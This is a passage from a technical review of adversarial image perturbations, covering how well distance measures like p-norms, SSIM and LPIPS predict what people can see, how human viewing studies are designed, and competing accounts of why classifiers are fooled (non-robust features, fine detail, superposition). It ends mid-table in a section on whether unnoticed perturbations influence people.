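The results depend on how people who gave up are counted. In the two single-value directions, about half the trials ended with the participant giving up, so a typical viewer's threshold was probably near or above 128 levels instead of 34.5. As a check, Sen and colleagues counted giving up as an infinite threshold and used the strength by which a quarter of participants had noticed the change. The 3-norm then had a κ of 20.3 for the panda, 5.7 for the macaw and 7.6 for the cat, and the ∞-norm had 17.1, 21.6 and 24.2. Across both methods, the lowest κ for each picture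 ranged from 5.7 to 17.1.

Directions that Sen and colleagues did not try could only widen the range, so they describe their κ as an underestimate. But both methods also make single dots seem easier to see than they are for a typical viewer, which inflates κ for the 1-norm, 2-norm and 3-norm and deflates it for the ∞-norm. The exact values of κ and the size of the 3-norm's advantage are therefore uncertain. The comparison of equal-sized changes to the cat does not depend on the single dots, and it is enough to show that no p-norm matches perception exactly.

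### One budget, two kinds of error

Two of the pictures show what these mismatches mean for an ∞-norm budget of 8. When participants strengthened the small box on the cat, the typical participant noticed nothing until the change reached 35 levels, but Inception v3 began to label the cat a lynx at 20. Changes of 20 to 34 levels therefore fooled the network without the typical participant noticing, and an attack search limited to the budget would miss all of them. The attacker did not need gradients to find these changes.

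On the panda, participants noticed the fast gradient sign pattern at 4 levels. The budget allows 8, so perturbations of this kind from 4 to 8 levels are false threats. (Goodfellow and colleagues' original panda perturbation was much weaker, at less than one level.) No single value of ε removes both errors. Lowering it to 3 would exclude the visible panda patterns but leave even more of the cat attacks outside the budget, while raising it to 34 would cover the cat attacks but also allow plainly visible noise.

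Sen and colleagues give three main limits. They tested only three photographs, they cannot say which measure would be correct, and participants saw the original first, which a real inspector may not have. Seeing the original first probably lowered the thresholds a good deal, because participants watched the change grow in place and could notice even a faint pattern as a flicker between steps. An inspector who sees only the altered panda might well miss a pattern of 4 levels. Participants also used their own computers and tablets, so screens and viewing distances varied.

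### Structural similarity

Structural similarity, or SSIM, is a formula for judging how much compression has degraded an image. It compares small windows of the two pictures, 7 × 7 pixels in Sen and colleagues' version, and multiplies three terms:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)] × [(σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)]

The first term compares the two windows' average brightness (μ), and the second compares their contrast, measured by the standard deviation (σ). The third compares their structure, meaning how closely light and dark pixels in one window line up with those in the other, using the covariance (σ₁₂). The small constants C prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole picture is the average over all windows.

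SSIM captures some of the masking that p-norms ignore. With the usual constants, adding fine noise with a standard deviation of 5 to a flat grey window lowers SSIM to about 0.70. Adding the same noise to gravel with a standard deviation of 40 lowers it only to 0.99. But SSIM changes little when brightness shifts uniformly. Brightening the flat window from 100 to 110 lowers SSIM only to 0.995, although the brightness formula from image compression predicts that a shift of about 5 levels would be visible.

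Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, cites a black-box attack by Gragnaniello and colleagues that keeps SSIM as high as possible. Sharif and colleagues also used SSIM to steer their attacks on photographs. At the same 2-norm of 6, people correctly labelled 89 percent of the images steered towards high SSIM and 57 percent of those steered towards low SSIM, so SSIM contains useful information that the 2-norm lacks.

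SSIM still makes both kinds of error. The slightly moved horse has an SSIM of only 0.36 with the original, so a strict SSIM limit would exclude it. But when Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, the SSIM was 0.95, higher than the 0.87 they got by adding random noise that left the subject unchanged. The enormous κ values for SSIM probably arise because a single changed pixel affects only the few windows that contain it, so averaging over the whole picture almost removes its effect, however visible the dot is.

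### Learned measures

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise images and compares the network's internal responses at several layers, position by position. The weights of the comparison come from people's judgments about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A lower score means greater similarity. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes LPIPS as closer to human vision than traditional measures, but adds that no computed measure always agrees with people. Attackers use LPIPS as a penalty or a limit in place of a p-norm, and defenders have trained models on attacks found within an LPIPS limit.

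Measuring visibility with a network may greatly overestimate how different two images look, because adversarial perturbations work by causing large changes in a network's responses. Sharif and colleagues recall that Goodfellow and colleagues found adversarial examples disappointing because researchers had hoped that distance in a network's responses would approximate the difference people see.

Sen and colleagues found such an overstatement in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. The median distance between the network's responses to the original and altered pictures was 1.8 when participants could just notice the scattered red values on the macaw, and 13.6 when they could just notice the projected gradient descent pattern. This is not a test of LPIPS, which uses several layers and weights fitted to human judgments. Inception v3 was also the network under attack, so the mismatch was probably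 larger than it would have been with another network. But an attacker who knows which network a measure uses can search for changes that score low on that measure, so a low LPIPS score is weaker evidence of imperceptibility when the attack was designed to produce one.

### Why ratings give a better picture of the same measures

Some of these measures do much better in rating studies. For *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues made 360 altered images by applying six gradient-based attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people compared each altered image with its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the average ratings, where 1 means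 that both put the images in the same order.

| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings | κ, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 0.958 | 46 to 163 |
| ∞-norm | 0.645 | 14 to 24 |
| Structural similarity | 0.939 | 11,786 to 255,502 |

The ∞-norm had the worst correlation of the 18 measures that Fezza and colleagues tested, yet it has one of the lowest κ values. The two experiments varied different things. Fezza and colleagues' images ranged from undamaged-looking to badly damaged, and all six attacks follow a network's gradients, so almost any measure that grows with the strength of the noise will put the images roughly in order. Sen and colleagues kept visibility at the threshold and varied the shape of the change from a single dot to the whole picture. A good correlation therefore supports using the 2-norm to compare different strengths of similar noise, but κ matters more for security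 because an attacker can choose the shape for which the measure is least accurate.

Fezza and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that p-norms are unsuitable and that existing image-quality measures are a solid alternative. The best measure, MAD, had a correlation of 0.973 with human ratings, but the 2-norm ranked images better than SSIM did and tied with PSNR, one of the proposed alternatives. The tie was inevitable because PSNR is a logarithm of the average squared change, so it puts images of equal size in the same order as the 2-norm. For unrestricted attacks, which make more varied kinds of changes, even the best automatic measure in *SCOOTER* rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

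### What each study design can prove

Since no formula can yet replace viewers, the strength of a claim about imperceptibility depends on what the viewers had to do.

| Task | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a change until it is visible | How visible different kinds of change are, in the same units | Cautious people submit later, and everyone sees the change grow |
| Label the picture | Whether the change is label-preserving | People may see the change and still give the right label |
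| Call a single picture altered or unaltered | Whether people detect the change without the original | Needs unaltered pictures for comparison |
| Pick the altered picture from a pair | Whether the two are indistinguishable | Stricter than most real viewing |
| Rate how visible the change is | Which of several attacks is more visible | Has no zero point without unaltered pictures |

The most direct test of whether people can distinguish an altered image from the original is to show them both and make them choose which is the original. Someone who sees no difference will be right about half the time. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), which studies attacks on systems that use product images to make recommendations, gave this test to 100 people, with 50 pairs each. If all 5,000 answers were independent guesses, the score would usually fall within 1.4 percentage points of 50 percent, so the test could detect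 even a slight ability to see the changes. With one person and 50 pairs, the margin would be about 14 points.

Letting people answer that the two pictures are the same makes the result harder to interpret. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, tested perturbations that protect photographs of faces from image generators. They showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of pictures at each perturbation budget and asked which picture was altered, with "both images are the same" as a third answer. Volunteers picked the altered picture 35 percent of the time at a budget of 4 levels, 60.8 percent at 8 and 88.3 percent at 16.

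Volunteers answered correctly 35 percent of the time, which Xu and colleagues took as chance for a question with three answers, concluding that the changes at 4 levels were indistinguishable. But an honest viewer who sees no difference will answer "the same", which was never correct, and score 0 percent instead of 33. If the other 65 percent of answers were all "the same", the volunteers would have seen the change in 35 percent of pairs. If 35 percent of answers picked the wrong picture and 30 percent were "the same", there would be no sign that anyone saw a change. Xu and colleagues report the two kinds of wrong answer as one figure, so either is possible. *IAP* (2025), a study of adversarial patches, has a fourth option, "both look adversarial", which raises the same difficulty.

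Ratings and preferences can show that one attack's changes are less noticeable than another's without showing that people miss them. Quan designed an attack that penalises changes in smooth areas more than changes to edges and texture, and asked 21 volunteers whether its images or those of a 2-norm attack looked closer to the originals. They chose the new attack's images in 52 percent of comparisons and the older one's in 17 percent, and could not decide in the rest. This is good evidence of an improvement, but both sets of images could still have been easy to tell from the originals.

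Quan showed 165 people single images and asked whether an attacker had altered each one. The images came from different stages of the search in two black-box attacks, and 20 unaltered photographs served as the baseline. One attack reached much smaller 2-norms than the other, but people did not flag its images less often. In one pair of squirrel images, the one with the smaller 2-norm had a visible colour distortion on the neck. People flagged images from late in the search of the attack with the larger 2-norms about as often as the unaltered photographs. However, the baseline comes from only 100 answers, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points.

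### Flag rates and false alarms

The viewer study of M-Attack-V2, the attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation. Participants wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the clean images at a budget of 16 levels and 6.9 percent at 8. Together with the flag rates for altered images, these false alarms give d′:

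| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42% | 2% | −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85 |
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88 |

At 16 levels, participants almost never flagged a clean image, and they flagged about 20 altered images for every clean one. They could evidently see the perturbation in many pictures but were cautious about saying so. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, people with a sensitivity of 1.85 would pick the altered image from a pair about 90 percent of the time, and those with a sensitivity of 0.88 about 73 percent. Xu and colleagues' volunteers, who faced a different attack, scored 88 and 61 percent at the same two budgets.

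The flag rate for altered images fell by about a third between the two budgets, but d′ fell by more than half. Participants flagged more clean images at 8 levels, which suggests that more of their correct flags were also guesses. The perturbation was considerably harder to see at 8 levels, though not invisible.

The false-alarm rate also determines how useful an inspector would be. If an inspector with the same rates as the participants at 16 levels checked 10,000 pictures, 10 of them altered, they would catch about 4 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 200 clean ones. An inspector who expected so few attacks would probably flag fewer pictures, and so miss more of the altered ones.

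Making the perturbation harder to see also weakened the attack. Against GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 68 percent of pictures at 16 levels, 44 percent at 8 and 13 percent at 4. Viewers did not judge any images at 4 levels.

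## Image features that classifiers use and people do not

People may not use part of a picture because it is too faint to see, like a change of one grey level; because it is visible but means nothing to them, like fine coloured speckle on a wall; or because it is meaningful but overlooked, like a small sign at the edge of a street scene that a driver has no reason to read. "Features people do not attend to" could refer to any of these, but only the overlooked sign is really a matter of attention, because the driver can read it once someone points it out, while the speckle would still mean nothing.

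Visual thresholds concern only how faint a pattern is, but a faint pattern may also be meaningless to people. One way to find out is to strengthen it. If people then recognise something in it, only its faintness was hiding it. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers both explanations for patterns that networks use and people cannot recognise: our eyes may not be sharp enough, or we may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

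### The argument for non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on such patterns. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training adjusts a classifier only to predict labels well, so it favours any pattern that helps. Ears and tails have no special status.
2. Ordinary photographs contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.
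3. Classifiers therefore come to rely on these patterns, along with the ones people use.
4. An attacker can reverse the fragile patterns and leave the others nearly intact, so the classifier changes its answer and people do not.

On this view, the classifier relies on patterns that normally do indicate a class, but the attacker has faked them. This could also explain transfer, since networks trained separately on similar pictures would learn many of the same fragile patterns. It would also help explain why networks are so sensitive to tiny changes, which the linear argument leaves open.

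To define these features, let y be +1 for one label and −1 for the other. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images and their labels. It is robustly useful if it still points to the correct label after the worst permitted perturbation:

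E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

where the minimum is over every δ within the budget. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but under attack its average falls below zero, so it points to the wrong label.

Suppose a classifier that separates cats from dogs can use two features, with these invented values:

| Feature | Average of y · f | Most an attacker can subtract | Average under attack |
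|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ears | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Faint pattern in the fur | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Sum of the two | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The sum gives the highest average score on ordinary pictures, so ordinary training favours it. When the pictures are attacked, only the ears still indicate the correct label, so adversarial training favours using the ears alone.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a robust feature combined with an easily altered signal meets the definition, even if the signal has nothing to do with the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such features could not have produced the results of their main experiment.

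### Training on wrong labels

In that experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile patterns predict labels. They chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 training picture, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give that label, and stored the altered picture under the new label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", which would look like a mistake to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

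They chose the new labels in two ways, at random or by a fixed rule that gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label. They also repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures, in percent, was:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
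| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. When the new labels are random, they have almost nothing to do with what people see in the pictures, so the network has to learn from the perturbations. What it learns also works on unaltered photographs, so the same patterns must occur there too.

Goh tested whether the perturbations also add faint traces of features people use, such as a hint of a cat's ears, and found that this leakage could account for only a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule is a stricter test. If every dog is labelled "frog", a network that learns from the visible animal will call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero. The 43.7 percent accuracy under this rule is therefore more convincing than the 63.3 percent, even though it is lower.

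Others have since repeated the experiment. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels and 33.4 percent with labels set by a fixed rule. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used random labels on five collections of small medical images, with a budget of 4 grey levels. On tissue slides, the network trained on wrong labels reached 59 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing and 89 percent for ordinary training. On X-rays for pneumonia, it reached 82 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

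Mouton and colleagues also measured how networks perform without these patterns. Adversarial training, which discourages their use, lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 89 to 76 percent. On slides altered by blur, noise, compression and similar damage, it raised accuracy from 25 to 46 percent. Non-robust features therefore help when new pictures closely resemble the training pictures, but can reduce accuracy when they do not. However, the damage was artificial, and the networks had not been trained on it. Such training might have narrowed the gap.

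Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, removing the fragile patterns from the training pictures. For each original, they altered another randomly chosen picture until an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original. The rebuilt pictures should contain mainly the features that this network uses. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way had good accuracy even under attack, which suggested that vulnerability comes partly from the data.

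This result has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10, they got these accuracies, in percent:

| Training | No attack | Budget of 3 levels | Budget of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |
| Ordinary, on rebuilt pictures | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |

Training on the rebuilt pictures gave the new network real protection against the weaker attack but almost none at the usual budget of 8. Crawford and colleagues found that the network was again relying on fragile patterns. They suggest that robust features are made up partly of non-robust ones, which a network can learn again from the rebuilt pictures.

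### When fine patterns mislead on ordinary photographs

Fragile patterns may also cause mistakes without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. With ResNet-50, a widely used design, the ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10 percent of the pictures, and the reverse was true on 4.3 percent. They suspected that fine patterns had misled the ordinary network on that 4.3 percent, so they filtered the fine detail out of those pictures. The ordinary network then labelled 31.8 percent of them correctly.

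Almost any change to the pictures would have produced some of this recovery. Zhang and colleagues had selected pictures that the ordinary network got wrong, so its accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Many of the pictures were probably borderline cases, which would also explain why, when they cropped 2 percent from the edges, about a third of the misleading pictures stopped being misleading but a similar number of others became misleading.

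They also moved the fine detail of misleading pictures onto other photographs. If the detail alone caused the error, the network should have given those photographs the same wrong label, but this happened in only 0.17 percent of pairs. The effect of a fine pattern on the network's answer evidently depends on the picture around it.

### Fine detail

Many accounts describe non-robust features as fine detail, or high spatial frequencies. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 pictures into coarse and fine parts. They show eight pictures for which a network correctly labeled the fine part, which people can barely see, but mislabeled the coarse part, which looks almost the same as the original.

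These are selected examples, and their other results suggest that fine detail alone is a poor guide. They trained networks on only the coarse or only the fine parts of pictures, split at the same point. Both networks labelled about 98 percent of their training pictures correctly. On whole test pictures, the network trained on coarse parts scored 75 percent, and the one trained on fine parts scored 10 percent, no better than guessing. The test put the second network at somewhat of a disadvantage, because whole pictures contain strong coarse patterns that it had never seen. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that non-robust features are simply fine detail, since networks trained on perturbations alone did far better than guessing. Low and middle frequencies also fool transformers, which is further evidence against that idea.

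In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues measured which frequencies people and networks rely on. They had 14 people and 76 networks sort low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and chair. They added noise in one frequency band at a time and found how strong it had to be to reduce accuracy to 50 percent. If weak noise in a band is enough, the person or network must depend on that band.

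People relied on a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide, meaning the highest frequency is twice the lowest. They use a similarly narrow band to read letters. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise too coarse or too fine to interfere with human recognition can still disrupt a network.

The experiment by Subramanian and colleagues gives good evidence that networks use frequencies people do not, but little evidence that this is why small perturbations fool them. The researchers compared versions of one network with increasing amounts of adversarial training and found that the more robust versions had wider bands, even further from the human one. Despite this result, they suggest that narrower bands might make networks more robust.

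### Texture and shape

Networks also use visible cues differently from people. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Subramanian and colleagues report that people label these pictures by shape 99 percent of the time. Most of the 76 networks did so for only 10 to 20 percent of the pictures, though transformers and networks trained on much larger collections did so more often. Networks with narrower frequency bands also tended to rely more on shape, and bandwidth accounted for 29 percent of the variation between networks.

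People can see and recognize the elephant skin on the cat, but they don't label the picture by it. Replacing an animal's whole skin is also a far larger change than most attacks allow. The texture results therefore show that networks and people can label a picture differently even when both have the same visible evidence, but they don't explain how an imperceptible perturbation works.

### Adversarial images without useful features

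Preetum Nakkiran objected in 2019 that some adversarial images contain no useful feature at all. He made them with an attack that had to fool one network while leaving other networks of the same design unaffected:

minimise L(attacked network, x + δ, t) + L(other networks, x + δ, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong label t, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct label y. If a perturbation worked by reversing a pattern that predicts the label, it should affect the other networks too, because they learned from the same pictures. Nakkiran then ran the relabelling experiment with these images, and the new network learned nothing useful. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy was 11.3 percent with random labels and 7.8 percent with a fixed rule, about the same as guessing.

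Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never ruled out other causes. They argued that networks will be vulnerable as long as useful, non-robust features exist and nothing discourages networks from using them. They also said the result supported their view, since a new network could learn nothing from perturbations that do not transfer. The reply is sound, but it defends a weaker claim than the title of their paper, because it allows that some adversarial images are features and others are bugs.

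Crawford and colleagues set out to measure how common each kind is. For every successful attack on a network, they took four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared the four's average scores for the original and the altered picture. They divided this difference by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the other networks respond as if the picture had changed class. A result near 0 means that they hardly respond, so the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a result below 0.1:

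| Budget, in grey levels | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.6 | – |
| 5 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16 | – | 24.5 |
| 32 | – | 3.5 |

At the usual budget of 8, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network changed something that the other networks also use. Quirks were much more common among the faintest attacks, which are the hardest for people to see. All five networks had the same design, which weakens the test because they may share quirks that come from the design and not from the photographs.

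Attacks that exploit quirks are also easily undone by further changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training to adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95 percent of the time, but images made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 86 percent of the time. This makes the method a poor choice for an attacker who cannot control what happens to the file.

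The two weaknesses respond to different defences. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It cut the share of quirk attacks from 39.6 to 16.2 percent at a budget of 3, but did not make the shared features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average change of about 3 levels with or without the method, and about 13 levels in an adversarially trained network.

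In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) also found that very small perturbations transferred poorly, though they studied image networks fitted to predict human brain activity, not classifiers. Perturbations computed against one ordinary network often had little effect on the others, although all the networks predicted brain activity about equally well. Perturbations computed against adversarially trained networks transferred better and changed the pictures in ways that made sense to people.

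### Features that serve only one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They noted that a meaningless mark stamped on every picture of a dog would also predict the label "dog" without capturing anything about dogs. They argued that a real feature should help a network learn about pictures in other ways.

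Researchers followed the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to build sets of pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on these sets by three methods that use no labels: recognising two altered copies of the same picture as a pair, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. To measure how much each network had learned, they trained a simple linear classifier on its internal responses. They compared these three methods with ordinary training with labels, and expressed each result as a share of the accuracy that the same method reached with the original pictures.

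On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79 percent of that accuracy with every method. The non-robust features did well when the networks trained with labels, but kept only 31 percent with the worst of the other methods. Perturbations computed against a network trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This description is fair, but it does not refute Ilyas and colleagues, who defined a useful feature as one that predicts the label. The test also favours training with labels, because Li and colleagues extracted the features from networks trained that way. Networks that learn by filling in missing patches may have different fragile features, which this procedure would not find. The results do rule out the idea that non-robust features describe a picture as fully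 as the features people use, only in a form we can't read.

### Shapes that appear when perturbations are averaged

The patterns in a perturbation may be meaningful to people but hard to make out. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that each network's perturbation contains part of a recognisable shape, hidden by noise that differs from one network to the next. If so, averaging perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and leave the shape.

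In one study, researchers attacked 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network. They averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph, then strengthened the average to make it visible. The outline of a shark or a frog appeared in the averages, while a perturbation from a single network looked like noise even when strengthened.

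Participants saw only the averaged perturbations and chose from the 20 class names. They named the class of the original photograph 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations scored 56 percent on the averaged ones and 5.5 percent on those made with a single network.

In these untargeted attacks, the shape was usually a negative of the object in the photograph, so adding it lowered the object's contrast. In targeted attacks, the perturbation more often contained parts of an object from the target class.

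The averaged perturbations were also stronger attacks. Four test networks labelled 81.8 percent of the original photographs correctly. With changes of about 5 levels per value, perturbations from a single network lowered this accuracy to 63.3 percent, and the averaged ones lowered it to 13.2 percent. Accuracy fell to between 32 and 37 percent when Menn and colleagues applied only the part of each averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, and to between 61 and 69 percent when they applied only the part outside it.

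So the part of a perturbation that many networks share has meaning for people, who miss it only because it is faint. This contradicts the view that perturbations work purely through patterns people cannot understand. It is weaker evidence about the perturbation from any one network, because averaging removes whatever is peculiar to that network, which may be much of what fools it. The participants may also have needed only an outline. If networks are most sensitive to changes on the object itself, the averaged perturbation will trace the object's outline, and people can recognize a shark from its outline even if the pattern inside means nothing to them.

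### Superposition

The superposition account locates the problem in how a network stores features. A layer with 500 units can represent 500 features without overlap by giving each its own direction in the space of the units' activity. To store more, it has to use directions that overlap, so that activating one feature slightly activates others. The value that the network reads for feature j is then

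aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ) over all other features i

where aᵢ is how active feature i is, vᵢ is its direction (a list of numbers with length 1), and vⱼ · vᵢ measures the overlap. Suppose that "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An ordinary picture activates few of them, so the interference is small. An attacker who activates all 50 by just 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat", although nothing in the picture looks like one. Small effects add up as they do in the linear argument, but over features instead of pixels.

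*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed, but left open how far this applies to real networks. Gorton and Lewis proposed that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

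They could not control superposition in a real network, so they looked for indirect signs of it in ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks designed to split a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of the classifier, as would be expected if their features overlapped less. In the classifier's last stage, an ordinary picture activated 126 features on average, and a picture altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. A picture altered by the fast gradient sign method activated 128, so that attack succeeds without activating many extra features at this stage.

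Gorton and Lewis also have an explanation for the relabelling experiment. A perturbation towards "cat" activates a mixture of features that overlap with "cat" and are useful in their own right, so a new network can learn something from it. If they are right, the experiment's result does not require photographs to contain a separate set of fragile patterns.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea more directly, using artificial tasks in which they could calculate the correct label after any perturbation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes without overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Transfer depended on whether two networks had arranged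 their features in the same way. When the training data left the arrangement open, 5 percent of attacks transferred, compared with 98 percent when the data forced a single arrangement.

They then trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the evidence from deep networks as indirect.

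The account changes what "non-robust" means. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility mainly as a property of patterns in the photographs. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. The network that went back to fragile patterns after training on rebuilt pictures is easier to explain this way than by the data alone.

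## Whether unnoticed perturbations also influence people

A perturbation can influence people who do not notice it. Noticing means being able to tell the altered picture from the original, and influence means that the change shifts people's answers about the picture in the direction the attacker chose. An example would be someone who cannot tell an altered photograph of a vase from the original but is slightly more likely to call the altered one cat-like. People can also notice a change without being influenced, as when someone sees specks on a handwritten 7 and still reads it as a 7.

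A perturbation's influence on people is hard to detect in ordinary viewing because the object in the picture is obvious. Suppose that a photograph of a vase supplies 100 units of evidence for "vase" and the perturbation adds one unit for "cat". Everyone asked to name the object will say "vase", with or without the perturbation. Now suppose that people see two copies of the photograph, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to choose the more cat-like one. The vase favours neither answer because it is the same in both copies. Impressions vary from moment to moment, but even a very weak signal should push the choices slightly away from an even split. Showing a picture so briefly that people sometimes fail to recognise the object can also expose a weak signal.

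### Brief display

In a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The team computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, with an added layer that imitated the blur of peripheral vision. They limited the perturbations to 32 grey levels, which is large enough for people to notice, so the experiment tests whether perturbations influence people but not whether unnoticed ones do.

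Noise could make a cat harder to recognise without making it look like a dog, so as a control the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same size by every p-norm and the same mix of fine and coarse patterns, but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks not used to compute the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5 percent of the answers.

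People also made more mistakes with the upright versions. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported these data again as their first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. The two papers therefore do not provide independent evidence about briefly displayed images.

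Flipped perturbations are an imperfect control because an attack may concentrate its changes on the parts of the picture that identify the animal, and flipping would then move those changes to less important parts. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5 percent with upright perturbations and 8.9 percent with flipped ones. They accept that some of the original effect may come from the perturbations hiding the animal.

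Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They perturbed a picture of something else, such as an airplane, towards "dog" or "cat" and offered participants only those two answers. Hiding the airplane would not favour either one. Participants chose the attacker's label more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. However, the perturbation budget was higher, at 40 levels, and the bias was statistically reliable only in their faster answers.

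### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with much smaller perturbations and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. The team attacked six networks together and searched for perturbations that still worked after rotation, resizing and shifting, because participants used their own screens. The table uses cats as the example, and the bias is the number of percentage points above 50, across all four budgets:

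| Experiment | Participants | First copy | Second copy | Bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat, perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks | The same cat, perturbed to look less like one | 3 to 5 |
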